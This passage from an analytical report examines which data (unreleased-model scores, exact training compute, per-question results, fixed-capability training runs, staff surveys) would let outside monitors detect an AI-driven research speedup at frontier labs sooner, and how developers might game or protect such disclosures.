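McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the threshold.

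## Which data would shorten the lag

A monitor can detect a speedup earlier by getting data sooner or getting better data. If every score arrives a month sooner, detection comes a month sooner. According to the lag formula, halving the scatter shortens T₀ (the lag with a very long baseline) by 37%, and doubling the number of models shortens it by 21%.

### From a research gain to a point on a chart

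Before outsiders can see the effect of a better training method, researchers have to test the method in small experiments, use it in a large training run and wait for the run to finish. The company may then use the model internally for months. After release, an evaluator tests the model and someone adds the result to an index. Some of these steps have documented durations.

| Step | Documented case | Time |
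|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next large run | Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November 2026 to January 2027 | At least 6 weeks extra |
| Internal use before release | Claude Mythos, February to June 2026 | 4 months |
| Testing | A METR time horizon evaluation | At least 1 to 2 weeks |
| Publication | OpenAI's data on its agents up to July 2026, published on 6 September | 5 weeks |

The two Anthropic cases come from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary on statements by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

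For a model like Mythos, release and testing alone take about four and a half months, nearly as long as the 5.4 months needed to detect a doubling of the index's slope with an 18-month baseline. Companies can shorten the wait by publishing scores before general release. Anthropic did this in April, about halfway through that period, with the system card for Mythos Preview.

A growing delay between training and release can hide part of a speedup. Suppose the pace of progress doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, while the company lengthens that delay from one month to four. The models released that year cover only nine months of progress, so public scores rise by 22.5 points and the doubling looks like a 1.5x speedup. Detecting the speedup then takes 10.4 months instead of 5.4. Sharing the dates on which models finished training would take almost no effort and would remove this distortion,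 but outsiders rarely get them. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date of the postponed training run or will see the run begin.

A new commitment by Anthropic could make early testing easier. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. An evaluator with access from the first day would have barely enough time to complete a time horizon evaluation.

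### Scores for unreleased models

Scoring models at the end of training removes the wait for release, which would have saved four months for Mythos. It also adds data points. The three unreleased Anthropic models that METR included finished training over about four months, a rate of nine a year from one company. In the index example, increasing the number of models from eight to 16 a year would shorten the lag in detecting a doubling of the slope from 5.4 to 4.0 months.

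Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, add much less than independent models do. Two checkpoints of one model share most of what makes the model score above or below the trend. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, adding a second checkpoint for every model shortens T₀ by about 3.5%, compared with 21% for adding a second independent model. The near-identical pairs that dprkay noticed in METR's graph may be checkpoints of the same model.

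Developers run these tests anyway, so producing the scores takes almost no extra work. A bigger problem is that developers can choose which scores to report. A developer that used to report one version of each model and now reports the best of four would raise its recent scores by about 2 points, by the earlier calculation for record-setters. A developer that wanted to hide a speedup could leave out its best model. A monitor can limit both problems by agreeing with the developer in advance that it will report scores for every training run above a certain size, always for the version its own staff use.

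### Exact training compute

Exact compute figures remove the scatter that outsiders' estimates add. In the earlier example with an 18-month baseline, they would shorten the lag in detecting a doubling of algorithmic progress to 9.6 months. That is about 10 months shorter than with estimates that are typically off by a factor of two, and about 27 months shorter than with estimates that are off by a factor of three. Exact figures help far less when the monitor has good reason to think compute growth was steady, because the uncorrected trend then also gives an answer in about 9.6 months.

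A developer could hide how much compute it has by multiplying all of these figures by the same secret number before sharing them. This shifts every estimate of b equally and leaves its slope unchanged, so the monitor can still learn how fast compute grew. It works only within one company, because figures with different secret multipliers cannot be combined in one trend line.

The easiest way to game the figures is to leave something out. As shown earlier, uncounted reinforcement learning alone could produce an apparent speedup of nearly 1.4 times. A monitor should ask for separate totals for the main training run, reinforcement learning, experiments and the production of training data. These totals would also help show what caused a speedup. Naam writes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of Anthropic's acceleration to faster growth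 in spending and other inputs, although their analysis does not determine how much AI contributed.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) gives an example of what detailed records can show. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but chips assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. An outsider who knew only about the restrictions would have expected a much larger fall in training activity.

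### Results for each question

Most published benchmark scores are a single percentage. With results for each question, a monitor can compare two models on the same questions, which cancels much of the luck in the choice of questions. Suppose an older model answers 60% of 200 questions correctly and a newer one answers 65%. From the percentages alone, the 5-point gain has a standard error of 4.8 points. If the detailed results show that the newer model solved 20 questions the older one missed, and missed 10 the older one solved, the standard error falls to 2.7 points. Reaching that precision from percentages alone would take more than 600 questions.

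The effect on the lag depends on how much of the scatter comes from testing error rather than real differences between models. If testing error accounts for half the variance in the index example, this improvement shortens the lag in detecting a doubling of the slope from 5.4 to 4.5 months.

Keeping the same test setup can shorten the lag more, because if the setup changes near the suspected break, the monitor has to allow for a jump. In the index example, allowing for the jump raises the lag from 5.4 to 6.7 months. Evaluators can avoid this problem by rerunning the older models under the new setup, if developers still make them available.

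Developers could train on any questions that become public, but the comparison needs only a number for each question and a record of whether the model solved it, so evaluators can keep the text private. METR saw more than this at Anthropic. Its list of the data, quoted by thezvi, includes sample tasks, graded answers and the amount spent on AI agents for each set of tasks. Evaluators can use the spending figures to compare models at equal cost.

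### Harder tasks before models solve the old ones

In January, METR (2026) described the intervals on its time horizons as "still very wide" and said it was adding long tasks to narrow them. The lag formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit. The interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 corresponds to a standard error of almost one doubling. If eight new models a year all had errors of that size, a doubling of the post-2024 pace would take about six months to detect, even with a very long baseline and no other scatter. Narrowing the interval to between 6 and 24 hours would cut this to about four months. The actual gain is probably smaller, because models tested on the same tasks share some errors.

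Once models solve nearly all the tasks, more testing hardly helps. The series gave no reliable reading for models at or above the level of Mythos Preview from April 2026, when Anthropic announced that model, until November, when METR updated the series with longer tasks. Building the longer tasks in advance could have avoided most of this seven-month gap.

Measuring how long people take to complete tasks need not be expensive by AI companies' standards. METR's January suite lacked measured human times for 26 of its 31 longest tasks. If those take 20 hours on average, paying three people $50 an hour to attempt each one would cost $78,000. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that a heavy user at OpenAI, at the 90th percentile, used $23,000 worth of AI agents a day in October. But the $78,000 excludes the cost of designing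 the tasks, finding qualified people and replacing those who give up. Fox notes that longer tasks are becoming more expensive to build and validate. Developers can also train on similar tasks, so evaluators need to keep some tasks private and replace them regularly.

### Repeated training to a fixed capability

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to repeatedly train models to the same capability and record how much compute each attempt needs. The NanoGPT speedrun is a small-scale public example. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible, using the same collection of text and the same kind of chips.

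This removes most of the scatter in estimates that compare different companies' models. In the earlier efficiency example, where σ was 1, detecting a doubling took 30 months with a three-year baseline. If controlled training runs reduce σ to 0.3, it takes about 9 months. With an 18-month baseline, the same reduction in σ shortens the lag from more than 15 years to just over 12 months, and testing every month instead of every two months shortens it to 8.6 months. The 0.3 figure is an assumption, but a fairly cautious one for runs that share the same target, data and hardware.

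Controlled runs also remove the need for k, and a doubling of algorithmic progress appears in them as a full doubling, not as the 1.5x bend it produces in a capability index. The monitor can later extend the baseline further back by training with methods from earlier years, as Hernandez and Brown did for image recognition.

The public speedrun is a poor guide to frontier progress. It includes only published methods. Its pace depends on how many people take part, and the easy gains on a fixed target eventually run out. It also measures time, so code that uses the chips more fully can set a record without reducing the number of arithmetic operations, and this report doesn't count that as algorithmic progress.

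A developer could run a private version with its current methods. Suppose it trains a model to each of three fixed targets every month, which at first takes 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP. Over a year, this would use about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1.3% of a single 10²⁵ FLOP training run, and less as methods improve. Several sizes are necessary because some gains grow with scale. The largest of these runs would still be a thousand times smaller than the 10²⁵ FLOP run, so a method's effect at full scale would remain uncertain. Reinforcement learning would need separate targets.

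Some of this information already exists. According to the list quoted by thezvi, the efficiency data METR saw at Anthropic included improvements in how well the company uses its chips and training data. A developer that wanted to appear slow could run the monthly test with last year's methods. To prevent this, an evaluator would have to check that the test uses the same methods as the company's latest large model.

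### Signs that AI is speeding up research

If AI speeds up research, the effect should be visible inside a company before it changes the scores of finished models. OpenAI has published the most detailed internal data on this. The update to its *Research acceleration* estimates how often AI agents complete the research tasks that staff give them. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) dates the update to 18 November.

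| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention.

By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. If the mix of tasks stayed the same, the length of task they could complete at a given success rate had therefore roughly doubled, at least, in seven months. Naam's reading that growth was slow can also be correct, because it covers only June to October and uses an 80% success rate, which agents reach only on tasks that take people about 15 minutes.

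Changes in the mix of tasks are a serious problem for either reading. In the November data, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code to run finished models. If the share of monitoring tasks rose from 20% to 60% and the rest were these coding tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% even if the agents didn't improve.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Its September report found notable growth in monitoring and technical help, which have high success rates, but also found that staff were delegating longer and more complex work, which lowers the overall success rate. Success rates for each type of task, combined using fixed weights, would remove much of this ambiguity.

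Figures on the use of AI are an even less direct measure of the rate of progress. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour working days for every working day of its human researchers. This figure measures running time, some of which produces nothing useful, although Fortune (2026) described it as more than three days of "research output".

At OpenAI, a large increase in agents' work has come with only a small apparent speedup in capability scores. Infobae reports that agents worked 11 times as much per researcher in October as in May. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024. Taken at face value, the score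 is rising 1.17 times as fast. A difference of 2.4 points a year would take 14 months to detect even with a very long baseline, so it could well be noise. Some of the benefit of the agents' work may also have come too late to affect models that had finished training by October.

OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these indicators because research has many bottlenecks. Suppose half the time between one model and the next goes on work that AI can speed up, and the other half on waiting for experiments and training runs. If AI makes the first half six times as fast, the whole process becomes 1.71 times as fast. If the indicator then doubles, so that AI makes that half 12 times as fast, the whole process becomes 1.85 times as fast, an increase of only 8%.

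A similar calculation applies to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work. Suppose AI did its share instantly and the rest took as long as before. Research would then be 1.15 times as fast with a share of 13%, 1.35 times as fast with 26%, and 2.1 times as fast with 52%. Doubling the share from 13% to 26% would raise the pace by 18%, while doubling it again would raise the pace by 54%. The index also excludes the benefit of AI assistance with work that people still lead, which METR considers the main source of the speedup so far.

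The amount of code an AI company produces may be more informative than it seems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, argues that under standard economic models this makes researchers more than twice as productive, if the code is as good and as concise as before. For example, if research output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, an eightfold increase in code doubles output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree. Even if he is right about individual researchers, a shortage of compute for experiments could keep the company's overall rate of progress well below double.

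### Staff estimates of their own productivity

Surveys are cheap and quick, but the answers are hard to interpret. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express, this was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because individual gains do not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

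People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In the METR trial where AI tools slowed down experienced developers, the 16 participants expected the tools to cut their time by 24% and afterwards still believed they had cut it by 20%, according to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. A constant bias of this kind would largely cancel out in a comparison of two surveys. But the bias may change as people get used to the tools or if the survey questions are reworded.

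METR criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic's summary had also counted a missing response as a negative one. METR recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that might give earlier warning.

Asking about trade-offs may produce less exaggerated answers. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. The first answer implies that 60 people with the agents do as much as 100 without them, or about 1.7 times as much per person. The second implies that having the agents is equivalent to having about 1.4 times as much compute. These answers are hypothetical and come from a different company,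 but they are much closer to METR's estimate of AI's effect on progress at Anthropic than a factor of 12 is.

Some questions also stop being useful as AI improves. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer with a model from 2024. Because almost all of them already chose the model, asking the same question again could not reveal a further speedup.

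Outsiders can also check public records for signs that research is speeding up. For METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush studied the rate of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Outsiders can collect these data without developers' cooperation, but the discoveries come after better models arrive, so the data are more useful for confirming a speedup than for early warning.

### Disclosure and confidentiality

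OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to track and publicly report indicators of recursive self-improvement, and says it will keep publishing its own even without such a law. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also called for mandatory safety rules, according to Fortune. Naam argues that Anthropic has released less detailed data than OpenAI and urges companies to compete on transparency. Another suggestion, which thezvi supports, is for Congress to subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report.

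Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. He proposed this as a safety measure, but it would also give outside evaluators time to test the model if they had access during the wait. Anthropic has separately promised to embed third-party evaluators. According to McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat, METR's assessment was not part of that commitment but shows why such access is valuable.

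Securities law has already prompted some disclosure. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a prospectus amendment filed on 10 November, said it had met its threshold of doubling the pace of progress. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. The legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus make the company's claim more credible, but investors could not check the forecasts behind it.

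Companies object that disclosure would reveal commercial secrets and help rivals move faster. OpenAI also says it must balance transparency against security and proprietary information. The objection is strong for training methods, but much weaker for the data that would shorten the lag most. Benchmark scores show how fast a company is improving without revealing its methods, and Anthropic let METR publish a graph that included its unreleased models, though it redacted most of the other key evidence. Developers could hide how much compute they use by applying a secret multiplier, and report the results of fixed-capability runs as an index that starts at 100. Rivals would still learn the company's pace, which could be sensitive, so confidential reporting to a government body or an independent evaluator may be more realistic than full publication.

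### Months saved

The table compares a monitor's options for detecting a doubling of algorithmic progress with an 18-month baseline. It uses the index example with 8 models a year, compute estimates typically off by a factor of two and a four-month wait for release, and it leaves out testing time. Each row changes only the data named, and all times are in months.

| Data | Statistical lag | Wait | Total | Saved |
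|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 20.2 | 4 | 24.2 | |
| Monthly training to a fixed capability | 8.6 | 0 | 8.6 | 15.6 |
| Exact compute, and scores at the end of training | 9.6 | 0 | 9.6 | 14.6 |
| Scores at the end of training for twice as many models | 13.0 | 0 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Exact compute | 9.6 | 4 | 13.6 | 10.6 |
| Scores at the end of training for the same models | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 | 4.0 |
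| Results for each question | 18.8 | 4 | 22.8 | 1.4 |

Which data saves the most time depends on what the monitor already knows. If compute growth was clearly steady, the lag before adding any data is only 13.6 months, and exact compute figures save almost nothing. Early scores for twice as many models then save the most, almost seven months. That estimate assumes the additional models are independent, so extra checkpoints would save far less.

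The table omits harder tasks because their value depends on how close models are to solving the existing ones. It also omits research indicators because nobody knows how to convert a change in them into a change in the rate of progress. These indicators are better suited to deciding when to ask a developer for its scores and compute records. Developers already have those scores and records, which would shorten the lag almost as much as monthly fixed-capability runs.
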